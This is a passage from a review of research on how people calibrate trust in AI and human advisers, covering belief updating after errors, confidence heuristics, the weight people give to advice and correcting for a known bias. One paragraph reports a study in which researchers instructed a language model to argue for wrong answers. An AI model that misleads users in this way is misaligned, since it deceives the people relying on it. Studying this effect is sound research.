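$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s+(1-r)\,w_f}.$$

If an error counts twice as much as a success, trust in a system that is right 80% of the time settles at 67%. The trust of the user in the earlier example would fall to 40% after five errors and need 40 successes to return to 80%. Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people who each rated their trust in a simulated drone system's threat alerts over 100 trials. Failures generally had the larger weight, which suggests that people overreacted to them. But a trust rating is not a probability, and someone might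 reasonably give a rating of 60 to an alarm that is right 80% of the time if missing a threat is serious. Four of the 39 reported almost no trust throughout, so the model could not describe them as learning from the system's performance, whatever weights it used.

Trust does not always recover slowly. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, trust fell after the automation failed but had begun to rise again ten seconds after the second failure ended. But *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) found that drivers' trust typically rose less after a failure than it had when they first used the automation. The Beta-binomial rule can also produce this smaller rise, because each success raises trust less as the record grows longer.

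### Belief changes compared with the rule

To apply the rule to a real person, researchers need to know how much experience that person's opening opinion is worth. Biswas and colleagues measured this before each task. They asked people how likely the AI was to be right, and what they would think after one right answer and after one wrong answer. Someone who says 80%, and would move to 82% after a right answer or 73% after a wrong one, has an opinion worth about ten outcomes. If the opinion is worth $n_0$ outcomes, the rule's belief before outcome $t$ is $m$, and $g$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the correct change is

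$$\frac{g-m}{n_0+t}.$$

People changed their beliefs by an average of 52% of the correct amount in the strictest analysis, which kept 3,430 belief changes from people whose initial answers were coherent. The average was between 47% and 49% in less strict analyses.

Updating at half speed would not by itself cause lasting distrust. A person who always moved half as far as the rule would fall from 80% to only 67% after five errors, and would return to 80% after the same 20 successes. Recovery takes longer than it should only if people react differently to successes and failures.

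Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed all 7,200 trials and found that 67.3% of the belief reports were unchanged from the previous one. Among the reports that did change, the average change was 95% of the size the rule called for, compared with 49% across all reports. This suggests that people often leave their estimates unchanged, which lowers the overall average, but change them by about the right amount when they do.

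The 95% figure should be read with caution because it comes only from reports that changed, a limitation noted in the paper. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten will report no change several times and then one large change, even if their belief shifts gradually. But rounding can't easily explain everyone whose reports stayed the same. The people who never changed a report in 30 trials began about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy and ended just as far away, while the others reduced their error from about 31 points to 21.

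Trust could recover slowly because people leave their estimates unchanged when only a small adjustment is justified. If a user believes a predictor is right 80% of the time and gives that belief as much weight as ten observed outcomes, a right answer justifies raising the estimate by less than two percentage points, while a wrong one justifies lowering it by about seven. A user who ignores small adjustments, and doesn't let them accumulate, will lower the estimate after errors but not raise it after successes. The reanalysis offers some support for this. Reports were somewhat less likely to change after right answers than after wrong ones, even when both were equally surprising. Among sequences in which beliefs changed, the model that most often fit best was one that treats successes and failures differently. But in simulated sequences of the same length, the method identified that model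 correctly only 40% of the time, so ten trials per task are too few to establish whether people do treat them differently.

A larger experiment also found that people reacted weakly to errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50¢ if it succeeded, under rules that made it best to bid what the chance was worth to them. Average bids were 27¢ after one error, 24¢ after three and 21¢ after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

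If participants had relied only on the tool's record, they would have valued the chance at 45¢, 35¢ and 25¢. Their bids fell by 6¢ instead of 20¢. Beta-binomial updating would produce a drop of that size if people's prior opinion of the tool carried as much weight as about 23 observed outcomes, which isn't absurd for adults who had used other AI tools. Participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool, which gave them reasons to bid low even after a nearly perfect demonstration. This would also narrow the range of bids.

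### Lower trust or a corrected reading of confidence

In the experiments by Biswas and by Anthis and their colleagues, the AI stated no confidence, so only people's beliefs about its accuracy could change. When an AI does state its confidence, a run of confident errors can change people's beliefs in more than one way. Suppose a user took an AI's 60% and 90% at face value before the errors. Afterward, the user might read them as 40% and 70%, which is lower trust in the system as a whole. Or the user might still take 60% at face value but read 90% as 70%, which is a corrected reading of high confidence. Either way, the user will bet less on answers given with 90% confidence, so researchers need to ask about several confidence levels to tell the two changes apart. In Li and Steyvers' learning model, the first change is a drop in baseline trust, and the second is mainly a drop in sensitivity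 to stated confidence.

The betting game measured something closer to general caution than to a diagnosis of overconfidence. After five confident errors, people were soon judging answers almost as accurately as the control group, so they were still using the AI's confidence well, but they bet less on their judgments. Over the session's 60 answers, including the five errors, the AI was underconfident on average, with a stated confidence of about 59% and an accuracy of about 64%. It was slightly overconfident above 70% confidence (on average 79% stated, 74% right), more overconfident below 45%, where every answer was wrong, and strongly underconfident in between.

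People can also lose trust in a system's answers when they learn only that its confidence is miscalibrated. In the city-photo experiments, people who received feedback and the warning about confidence had less trust in a miscalibrated AI's accuracy. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that their trust in its confidence scores was lower by about as much as their trust in its accuracy, at 0.74 points for the overconfident AI and 0.65 for the underconfident one.

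Even people who know that an AI is often wrong may not know why. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students rated how often the language model had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.0 for the model that had been right in all four early conversations, 4.6 for the one right in half and 5.6 for the one that had always been wrong. The researchers had told the always-wrong model to argue for wrong answers. But when students who had talked with it were asked about the cause of its errors, they rated honest mistakes (5.7) almost as highly as instructions to mislead them (5.9).

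## Judging overconfident human advisers

Psychologists have two rival accounts of how people judge overconfident financial advisers, witnesses and others. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, argue that people use a confidence heuristic, assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, argue that people also consider whether the confidence was deserved. In later work they called this the presumption of calibration. People assume that an adviser's confidence matches their accuracy until they see evidence against it, and then they hold confident errors against the adviser.

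Both accounts predict that the more confident adviser will be more persuasive when nobody knows the outcomes. Once outcomes are known, overconfidence should still make advisers more persuasive if people rely on the heuristic, but it should backfire if people only presume that advisers are well calibrated.

### Choosing between financial advisers

In Price and Stone's three experiments, college students compared two fictional advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students saw how the stocks turned out. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) reports that two thirds of the students, after comparing estimates for 24 stocks, would rather have hired the overconfident adviser. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013)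 reports that the advisers always predicted the same direction and were each right 18 times, but one was about 15 percentage points more confident.

Confidence also affected how many correct judgments the students thought each adviser had made, even though the numbers were equal. Their preference for the overconfident adviser is easier to defend than this mistake. Suppose the moderate adviser gave every prediction 75% confidence and the other gave every prediction 90%. Six errors in 24 predictions would then favor a true accuracy of 75% over 90% by about 9 to 1, which is good but not overwhelming evidence. The fixed test described earlier would need about 33 outcomes to tell the two rates apart.

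The overconfident adviser was also closer to the truth on 18 of the 24 stocks. With these figures, the average distance between forecast and outcome is 0.30 for the overconfident adviser and 0.375 for the moderate one. The Brier score squares the distances, which puts the moderate adviser ahead, with 0.188 against 0.210. A student who compared the advisers stock by stock, or averaged the plain distances, would have picked the overconfident one. A client who bought whatever an adviser expected to rise would have done equally well with either.

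Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except in situations that offered a lot of certainty. But in Price and Stone's third experiment, students who enjoyed thinking hard were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. Both results may be right, because enjoying thought and reflecting before answering are different traits.

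### Witnesses who make a mistake

Tenney and colleagues tested their account with invented court testimony. Jarrett (2007) reports in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* that 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either certain or openly unsure, and in half the versions also made an error, saying the thief had left an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one.

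In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting testimony from two witnesses to a car accident. One witness was certain about everything, and the other was less sure about what they had been doing earlier that day. Participants at first believed the certain witness more. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about the earlier part of the day. The certain witness lost more credibility, and participants now found the other witness at least as credible.

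Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) then separated calibration from confidence in general. In some versions of the accident story, the less confident witness was sure of a detail that was wrong and unsure of one that was right. They concluded that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated* (Lebensfeld, 2022) describes another version, in which a confident witness named the wrong passenger. When participants then learned that the passenger had an identical twin, the witness's credibility returned to its earlier level.

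Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) found in *Speaker trustworthiness* that confident speakers also lost trust when they were right, if their evidence turned out to be weak. In an example from the paper, a witness names the right passenger, but camera footage shows that the witness could not have seen the passenger's face.

Considering why an adviser was wrong is sensible when there are few outcomes to judge by. Mistaking someone for their twin is little evidence about the reliability of a witness's other claims, because such mix-ups are rare. But calibration depends on how often predictions are right, whatever the reasons for the errors, and the 5% of errors expected from a predictor calibrated at 95% confidence already includes some bad luck. Since most errors have some explanation, a checker who excused every understandable one might never find a predictor overconfident.

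These experiments also made miscalibration unusually easy to detect, because a single error refutes a claim of certainty. Even so, people may need to be paying attention to notice it. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes a related experiment in which adults believed the better-calibrated witness, while five- and six-year-olds and adults with divided attention relied on the witness who was always confident.

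How advisers express their confidence also affects how people judge them. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) had people compare a confident person with a cautious one, then revealed how each had performed. Participants judged people who had stated unjustified confidence in words less favourably than cautious people. They still preferred those who had shown it only through their manner, unless it was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. It is hard to show that someone's manner was too confident because it doesn't specify a probability, such as 70% or 95%. People can check a numerical probability, but only if they have outcomes to compare it with.

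### Guessing weights from photographs

Sah and colleagues varied an adviser's confidence and accuracy separately. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants spread their probability over 14 ten-pound ranges, saw which range an adviser favored, and could then revise their estimates. They believed the adviser had seen full-body pictures. Better estimates raised their chance of winning $100.

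For each of the first five photographs, participants saw the adviser's confidence and then learned the true weight. Each participant had one of four advisers, who were either right all five times or wrong all five times. Afterwards, participants rated the adviser's credibility on six statements, such as "I trusted my advisor." The last column below gives the probability of each adviser's record if the stated confidence had been calibrated.

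| Adviser's average confidence | Right answers in first five | Credibility rating | Probability of this record if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 4.00 | 77% |
| 30% | 5 | 3.67 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 0 | 2.23 | 0.00003% |
| 30% | 0 | 2.84 | 17% |

Confidence raised an accurate adviser's credibility and lowered an inaccurate one's, as Tenney and colleagues would predict. But accuracy mattered more than calibration. Participants rated the adviser who was always right at 30% confidence well above the one who was always wrong at 30%, even though the first was badly underconfident.

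The weight that participants gave to the advice shows a different pattern. Sah and colleagues measured it as

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|\text{final estimate}-\text{initial estimate}|}{|\text{advice}-\text{initial estimate}|}.$$

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 180 and settles on 165 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. For the last five photographs, participants saw advice without a confidence figure and received no feedback. The average weight was 0.84 for advisers who had been right earlier and 0.54 for those who had been wrong. The adviser's earlier confidence made no significant difference. Participants rated the confident but inaccurate adviser the least credible, but they did not clearly give this adviser's later advice less weight than the unconfident, inaccurate adviser's.

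Advice that was off by 20 or 30 pounds might still have improved some of the participants' estimates, because they were guessing from a face and the adviser's wrong answers were only two to four ranges from the truth. A weight of 0.54 may therefore be more reasonable than it seems for an adviser who had been wrong five times in a row.

The test was far easier than telling 80% accuracy from a stated 90%, which takes about 69 outcomes. If an adviser's 95% is calibrated, two errors in a row have a probability of 1 in 400, so an ideal checker would have strong grounds for suspicion after two photographs. Sah and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Price and Stone's because a 15-point difference in confidence was too small for Price and Stone's students to notice. They also point out that those students had no apparent financial reason to watch the advisers' records closely.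 People may therefore penalize confident errors when they are obvious but still favor the more confident adviser when miscalibration is hard to see. People can also correct for a known bias without rejecting the adviser, though participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* corrected too little.

### When feedback is missing or has a price

In their second study, Sah and colleagues gave 377 people five photographs each and varied the feedback. Some participants learned for free after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, some could pay to find out, and some never learned. The table compares averages for accurate and inaccurate advisers, and for confident and unconfident ones.

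| Feedback | Credibility: accurate / inaccurate | Credibility: confident / unconfident | Weight of advice: accurate / inaccurate | Weight of advice: confident / unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 4.34 / 2.69 | no significant difference | 0.82 / 0.53 | no significant difference |
| None | no significant difference | 3.54 / 3.20 | no significant difference | 0.93 / 0.60 |
| For sale | 3.35 / 3.06 | no significant difference | no significant difference | 0.77 / 0.54 |

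Participants without feedback could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, so it was reasonable for them to follow the more confident ones. They gave a confident, accurate adviser a credibility rating of 3.54, compared with 4.41 from people who knew the adviser had been right, but both groups gave the advice about the same weight (0.89 and 0.84).

When participants could buy feedback, the adviser's accuracy affected their credibility ratings, but only the adviser's confidence had a significant effect on how much weight they gave the advice in their own estimates. Whether people appear to judge advisers by their records or by their confidence therefore depends on whether a study looks at ratings or estimates.

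Feedback cost one lottery ticket per photograph, and a perfect estimate earned two. Participants had to order feedback before seeing the photograph and received it after their final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs. Most people bought none, which is not surprising given that there were only five photographs. Those with confident advisers bought feedback on an average of 0.63 photographs, compared with 1.58 for those with unconfident advisers, and 35% bought any, compared with 53%. Sah and colleagues assigned the advisers at random, so the difference in confidence probably caused the difference in checking.

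People who presume calibration have a reason to behave this way. They expect an adviser with 95% confidence to be right, so paying to confirm it seems wasteful, whereas they are much less sure whether an adviser with 30% confidence will be right. But if the confident adviser is overconfident, people need feedback to discover it. The presumption of calibration therefore discourages people from collecting the evidence that is supposed to override it.

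If checkers verified a predictor's answers at the same rates, they would need about 550 answers from a confident predictor to collect 69 outcomes, but only about 220 from an unconfident one. Sah and colleagues did not test whether people also check one adviser's confident answers less often than the same adviser's unconfident ones. Doing so would be natural and a good way to find errors, since rechecking predictor A's low-confidence answers catches most of its mistakes. But a checker who rechecked only those answers would collect no outcomes at 90% confidence and would not notice overconfidence at that level, so testing calibration requires verifying some high-confidence answers too.

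Participants who bought no feedback gave confident advice a weight of 0.83 and unconfident advice a weight of 0.42. Those who bought some gave the two almost equal weights, 0.67 and 0.68. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of feedback, because people chose whether to buy it and the buyers may already have been more skeptical.

### Agreement in place of outcomes

People who never see outcomes can still notice how often an adviser agrees with them. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments on this, with 360 participants and computer-generated advisers. Participants worked with two advisers in turn, then chose between them on each later question. Some judged which of two boxes contained more dots, and others whether historical events came before or after a given year.

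The agreement formula from the city-photo experiment, which assumes independent errors, becomes simpler with two possible answers. For a participant with accuracy $h$ and an adviser with accuracy $a$,

$$P(\text{agree})=ha+(1-h)(1-a)=(1-h)+(2h-1)\,a.$$

The difference in agreement between two advisers equals their difference in accuracy multiplied by $2h-1$. Participants were right on 71% of the dot questions, so a 20-point gap in the advisers' accuracy produced a gap of about 8 points in agreement. On the history questions, participants were right only 59% of the time, and a similar accuracy gap produced an agreement gap of about 4 points. If participants were right 50% of the time, they would agree equally often with both advisers, and below 50% they would agree more often with the worse one.

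The table shows how often participants chose the more accurate adviser when one was right 80% of the time and the other about 60%. The last column shows the expected rate for someone who always chose the adviser with the better record, judged by right answers when there was feedback and by agreements when there was none.

| Task | Feedback | Questions with each adviser beforehand | Participants' choice of better adviser | Choice by perfect counting |
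|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | no | 60 | 57% | 83% |
| History | no | 15 | 45% | 58% |
| History | yes | 15 | 67% | 90% |

The 45% does not differ significantly from chance, and even perfect counting would have done little better after 15 history questions. In the other two conditions, participants had useful evidence and used only part of it. A person could also beat this counting rule by giving more weight to agreement on questions they felt sure about.

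People preferred advisers who agreed with them, even when those advisers were no more accurate. In the dot task, Jaquiery and Yeung matched two advisers at 71% accuracy but had one agree with participants 77% of the time and the other 52%. Participants chose the more agreeable adviser 61% of the time. With a similar pair in the history task, they chose the more agreeable adviser 63% of the time without feedback and 52% with feedback. When one adviser was accurate and the other agreeable, participants without feedback showed no overall preference, although many individuals strongly favored one or the other. Participants with feedback chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time.

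Schoar and Sun (2025) found a similar preference in an experiment on investment advice. People rated advice higher when it matched what they already believed, but they moved their beliefs towards it whether it matched or not. A checker's opinion of an adviser can therefore be a poor guide to how much influence the adviser has.

People also judge a source by whether its confidence seems plausible in the circumstances. Lebensfeld describes earlier experiments in which participants learned that a witness had seen a crime in poor conditions, such as in bad light or from far away. Learning this reduced their belief in highly confident witnesses more than in moderately confident ones, so that they believed both about equally. They may have discounted the highly confident witnesses too much, because some researchers argue that a highly confident identification from a fair lineup is usually accurate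 even after a poor view.

Agreement with an adviser is a misleading sign of accuracy when the adviser and the checker make the same mistakes. *The Expert and The Charlatan* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2020) gave people in Britain eleven multiple-choice questions about economic policy and two computerized advisers. The "Expert" was right 85% of the time. The "Charlatan" always gave the answer most popular among laypeople in a pilot study, which was right on six of the eleven questions (55%). Participants knew the two approximate accuracy rates but not which adviser had which. Although they earned more if they picked the better adviser, most picked the Charlatan.

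In the pilot, an average of 63% of people chose the most popular answer. If that held for every question and the other answers were equally popular, a typical participant would have been right about 40% of the time and would have agreed with the Charlatan on 63% of questions and with the Expert on about 37%. More frequent agreement would then have been a reliable sign that an adviser was worse. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told participants how the Charlatan chose its answers and how popular those answers had been. Participants could have worked this out from that information, but most still chose the Charlatan. When participants later learned the correct answer after each question and could change advisers, they moved towards the Expert, but more slowly than Bayes' rule would justify, and some never did.

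## Correcting for an adviser's known bias

Someone who knows that an adviser is right only 60% of the time when it says 90% can still use the adviser by subtracting 30 points. The city-photo experiments were a poor test of this kind of correction, because the warning gave the direction of the AI's bias but not its size. In two other sets of experiments, people could also learn the size, either from a long record or from the researchers.

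### Choosing between two advisers

Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, illustrate the correction with two classmates. Anna and Emma both scored 70% on their last maths test, but Anna had expected 100% and Emma 60%. Now Anna is 90% sure that she can solve an equation, and Emma is 70% sure that she can. Anna's record suggests subtracting 30 points and Emma's suggests adding 10, so Emma is the better person to ask, at about 80% against 60%. If an adviser has accuracy $a$ and average confidence $m$, and the bias is the same at every level, a stated confidence of $c$ should be read as

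$$c + (a - m).$$

In the experiment, 60 people watched two fictional players for 120 rounds. In each round, the players said whether an "alien" was in the left or the right picture and showed their confidence on a slider, and then the correct answer appeared. Every 30 rounds, participants saw a summary of each player's correct answers and average confidence. They then placed 60 bets on where the alien was, without seeing the pictures or learning the outcomes. The two players always disagreed, so for each bet participants had to choose which player's advice to follow.

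Participants chose between two advisers, and each participant did this with two different pairs. In one pair, both advisers were equally accurate but only one was calibrated. The other was underconfident for half of the participants and overconfident for the rest. Stanciu and Fiser predicted that people would correct for this bias, which would shift the boundary between choosing one adviser and the other by 15 points of confidence. For example, they would choose an underconfident adviser unless the calibrated one was at least 15 points more confident. The second pair was a control.

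The table shows how much higher the first adviser's stated confidence had to be before people chose that adviser. A negative number means people chose it even when its stated confidence was lower.

| First adviser / second adviser | Lead needed, if people correct | Lead needed, observed (95% interval) | Would rather work with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical (control) | 0 | −0.1 (−2.8 to 2.7) | 47% |
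| More accurate / less accurate, equally confident (control) | −15 | −13.2 (−17.4 to −9.6) | 90% |
| Calibrated / underconfident, equally accurate | +15 | −3.8 (−6.8 to −0.9) | 77% |
| Calibrated / overconfident, equally accurate | −15 | −0.4 (−3.2 to 2.3) | 40% |

People made nearly the whole shift when the advisers differed in accuracy, but none of it when the advisers differed in confidence. With the underconfident adviser, they moved slightly in the wrong direction. Lack of evidence is unlikely to be the reason, because participants had seen 120 outcomes. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a 15-point gap takes about 20 to 65 outcomes for advisers who are right 70% or 80% of the time.

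The arithmetic is the same in both cases, since $a - m$ differs by 15 points whether the difference comes from accuracy ($a$) or average confidence ($m$). A person who added accuracy to stated confidence but forgot to subtract average confidence would switch at −15 in the second row and at zero in the others, which is close to what happened. The second row is therefore weak evidence that people can recalibrate, because they may have just favored the adviser with more correct answers.

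The correction may have seemed less appropriate because Stanciu and Fiser kept the two advisers' average confidence about equal during the bets. An adviser who had been much less confident than the other while participants watched was now about as confident. Without feedback, participants could reasonably have wondered whether that adviser had started to report confidence differently. They also had little to gain from the correction. It changed the best choice on about a third of the bets, and only where the two advisers' corrected probabilities were fairly close. Ignoring it would have lost roughly three or four bets out of 60, and the whole bonus was £1.

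Stanciu and Fiser are cautious about the comparison with the overconfident adviser. The average was about zero, but people varied widely, and neither attentiveness nor skill at estimating the advisers' accuracy explained the variation. They suggest that calibration had some effect, because the more confident adviser had an advantage only when it was also the calibrated one. But they want replications with other advisers before ruling out that people simply followed confidence and had a vague impression of accuracy. People may also have interpreted the slider, which had verbal labels instead of numbers, differently than the researchers intended.

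Participants also used too little information when they stated their own confidence in a bet. It closely followed the confidence of the adviser they chose and hardly depended on the other one. Suppose that two calibrated advisers disagree, one with 80% confidence and the other with 70%, and that their errors are independent. Exactly one of them is right, so the chance that it is the first is

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.7}\approx 63\%.$$

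Someone who repeats the first adviser's 80% confidence is overconfident by 17 points, although neither adviser was overconfident. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence similarly moved towards an AI's stated confidence. Stanciu and Fiser point out that if people generally prefer confident advisers and then adopt their confidence, overconfidence could grow as information passes from person to person.

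### Seven artificial advisers

Unlike the people placing bets about the alien, people who get advice usually have an opinion of their own. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, by Joshua Zonca and colleagues, examines this situation. Its 89 participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, marked the direction in which some of the dots were moving together, and gave their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's direction and confidence, marked a final direction, and learned the true one. An answer counted as right if it was close enough to the true direction, and a random guess had an 11% chance of being right.

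Each participant worked with seven advisers, for 54 trials with each. The researchers modeled the advisers on the participant's earlier results. One adviser matched the participant in every respect. Two differed in accuracy, one 20 points higher and one 20 points lower, and two differed in average confidence by the same amounts. The last two differed in discrimination, which is how well an adviser's confidence indicates whether its answers are right. One had strong discrimination and the other had none.

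Influence is the same measure as the weight of advice in Sah and colleagues' experiments. It is 0 if people kept their own answer and 1 if they fully adopted the adviser's.

Zonca and colleagues compared each decision with a Bayesian benchmark, a version of the ideal checker that also makes the final choice. On each trial, the model calculates the most probable direction from both answers, both confidence ratings, and what earlier feedback has shown about the accuracy, average confidence and discrimination of the participant and the adviser. It starts with no information about each new adviser and updates after every outcome, using only outcomes the participant has also seen.

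In the first experiment, 46 people had to learn from feedback what the advisers were like. Advice raised their accuracy from 42% to 51% on average. The benchmark would have been four to five points higher, so people obtained about two thirds of the available improvement. Good advisers offer more to gain, but people fell 12 points short of the benchmark with the more accurate adviser and 8 points short with the one whose confidence was most informative. They did about as well as the benchmark with the less accurate adviser and the one with uninformative confidence.

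The advisers' average influence was 0.36. Zonca and colleagues take 0.5 as the rational level because the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants. The shortfall reduces accuracy only slightly if people really average the two answers. If the errors of two equally good judges are independent, giving the adviser a weight of $w$ multiplies the average squared error by $(1-w)^2+w^2$. That is 0.50 at equal weights and 0.54 at a weight of 0.36, so the lower weight gives 92% of the reduction in error that equal weights would give.

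But people often don't average their own answer with the advice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* describes earlier findings that they often keep their own answer, sometimes settle on a value in between and sometimes adopt the advice completely. An influence of 0.36 could therefore mean that someone copies the adviser on 36% of trials and ignores the advice on the rest. How well this works depends on whether they copy on the right trials, and the adviser's confidence helps them choose.

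### How much people rescaled confidence

People gave more confident advisers more influence even when they were no more accurate. To see how much they corrected for this, one can separate the adviser's confidence on a particular trial from its average confidence. Let $\Delta c$ be the adviser's lead over the participant in confidence on the trial, $\Delta m$ its lead in average confidence and $\Delta a$ its lead in accuracy. Leaving out discrimination, the fitted relationship is

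$$\text{influence}=\text{constant}+s\,\Delta c-k\,\Delta m+q\,\Delta a.$$

$k$ is 0 for someone who takes confidence at face value and $s$ for someone who corrects fully. With full correction, an adviser who is always 20 points more confident gains no influence from being 20 points more confident this time. The table gives the change in influence for a 20-point lead, calculated from the first experiment's regression results.

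| 20-point lead in | People | Benchmark | People's response as a share of the benchmark's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on this trial | +0.102 | +0.144 | 71% |
| Average confidence (the correction) | −0.046 | −0.116 | 40% |
| Accuracy | +0.058 | +0.170 | 34% |

People's corrections removed a little under half of the influence that a habitually confident adviser would otherwise have gained, while the benchmark correction removed about four fifths. After people's corrections, 20 extra points of confidence still gave an adviser about as much influence (0.056) as 20 extra points of accuracy (0.058).

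This is still more correction than Stanciu and Fiser found. If their participants had also corrected by a little under half, the switching points would have moved about seven points in the predicted direction, which both intervals rule out. Continuing feedback may explain the difference. Zonca and colleagues' participants saw the outcome after every decision, so they could trust an adviser's high confidence less after it had turned out to be misplaced, without working out the adviser's bias. Participants in Li and Steyvers' dot-display experiment also had immediate feedback, and most learned to use a miscalibrated AI's confidence well.

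People also responded far too little to changes in the adviser's confidence from one trial to the next. This shortfall was over seven times as large as the one for changes in their own confidence. They therefore overrated advisers who were always confident and underreacted when an adviser was more confident than usual.

### Telling people the advisers' records

The first experiment could not show whether people failed to correct for the advisers' bias or had not learned enough about the advisers. After each adviser, participants estimated its accuracy. They recognized which advisers were better and worse than themselves, but their estimates for the most and least accurate advisers differed by only 16 points, when the true difference was 40. They did not reliably notice when an adviser's confidence was more informative, although they benefited when it was.

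In the second experiment, 43 other people saw a screen before each adviser. It showed the adviser's accuracy and average confidence as percentages, next to the participant's own. A graph showed how each one's confidence was spread over right and wrong answers, and the researchers had explained how to read it. Feedback continued as before. This disclosed much more than the warning in the city-photo study, since it gave people every number they needed to make the correction.

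It made little difference. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53%, and average influence was 0.35. People still fell short of the benchmark by 10 points with the more accurate adviser, 6 with the more informative one and 4 with the adviser that matched them. They again corrected too little for advisers' high average confidence and gave those advisers too much influence. An index of how close each decision was to the ideal rose by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.05.

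There were some signs of improvement. People responded closer to the ideal when an adviser was more confident than they were on a given trial. Advice from the adviser with informative confidence raised accuracy by 15 points, compared with 11 in the first experiment. A larger gain is plausible because people had failed to notice that adviser's quality when they weren't told about it. But the two experiments involved different people, and the four-point difference could be chance.

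Participants also saw their own average confidence and accuracy on the screen, but they did not fully correct for their own overconfidence either. Their confidence averaged 63%, and their accuracy was 47%. This 16-point gap was smaller than the 23-point gap in the first experiment, so the information helped, but most of the overconfidence remained.

### Why people fell short

Zonca and colleagues attribute the shortfall to egocentric discounting, which means giving too much weight to one's own judgment and confidence, and to difficulty applying general knowledge about an adviser to individual decisions. A University of Milano-Bicocca news item about the research, *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), compares this to telling oneself a little too often that an expert knows more on average but is wrong in this particular case.

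Egocentric discounting is well established. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews the research, describes experiments in which people combined other people's estimates well as long as their own was not among them. In another experiment, researchers secretly swapped the labels on each participant's own estimate and the advice. People then favored the answer they believed was theirs. It is hard to explain this by people knowing the reasons for their own answers better than an adviser's, because swapping the labels did not change which answer they had reasons for.

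But egocentric discounting cannot explain why people failed to correct for confidence in Stanciu and Fiser's experiment, where they had no answer of their own. The second cause fits both sets of results better. In the table above, people responded 71% as strongly as the benchmark to confidence, which was on the screen, but only 34% to 40% as strongly to accuracy and average confidence, which they had to remember from earlier experience. If they had responded to every cue at 71% strength, their correction would have been as strong as the benchmark's, relative to their response to confidence, and confident advisers would have gained only about 0.02 in influence from their higher average confidence.

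*Using Advice and Assessing Its Quality* (2000) also found that people were better at assessing advice than at using it. People received advice from four sources, used it to make a judgment, and separately estimated the probability that each piece of advice was right. Combining the advice according to their estimates gave better answers than their own judgments did. Using four pieces of advice at once seems to have been harder than assessing each one.

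Zonca and colleagues connect the second cause to a more general pattern. In *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025) ran 31 experiments with 8,200 people to test how much decisions changed when one relevant number, such as a wage or an interest rate, changed. In 93% of the experiments, people who were less sure they had made their best decision responded less to the number. Increasing the incentives tenfold made no meaningful difference. These tasks usually involved a single number, whereas a person taking advice has to combine several, so the pattern supports the explanation but does not test it. It also does not explain on its own why people discount some relevant numbers more than others.

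People can also adjust too little because they follow a fixed habit. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people forecast demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm, and sometimes knew something useful that it did not. They tended to average the two forecasts with the same weights whether or not they had such knowledge, which increased their error by 20% to 61%. Showing them which information the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%. An intervention that steered them from averaging toward adjusting the algorithm's forecast only for what they alone knew reduced it by 34%.

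The second intervention worked by giving people an easier task, and the same could be done for calibration. If an adviser's bias is known, software can subtract it and show 60% instead of 90%. People would then have to trust the corrected figure, but they would not have to remember the bias and correct for it on every trial. Neither Stanciu and Fiser nor Zonca and colleagues tested this.

People also varied in how well they used advice. In Zonca and colleagues' experiments, participants came closer to the benchmark if they were less overconfident or if their own confidence was more informative. The link with informative confidence remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The third of participants closest to the benchmark gained 13 points from advice on average, while the third furthest from it gained between zero and two points from most advisers. Some difference was inevitable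 because the researchers sorted people by how well they used advice, but it was large enough that the averages describe many participants poorly.

### Whether the benchmark is fair

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can blame a poor result on bias only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Of 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. The paper also separates four ways people can lose performance: they may start with the wrong beliefs, misread the information, update their beliefs badly, or choose the wrong action given what they believe.

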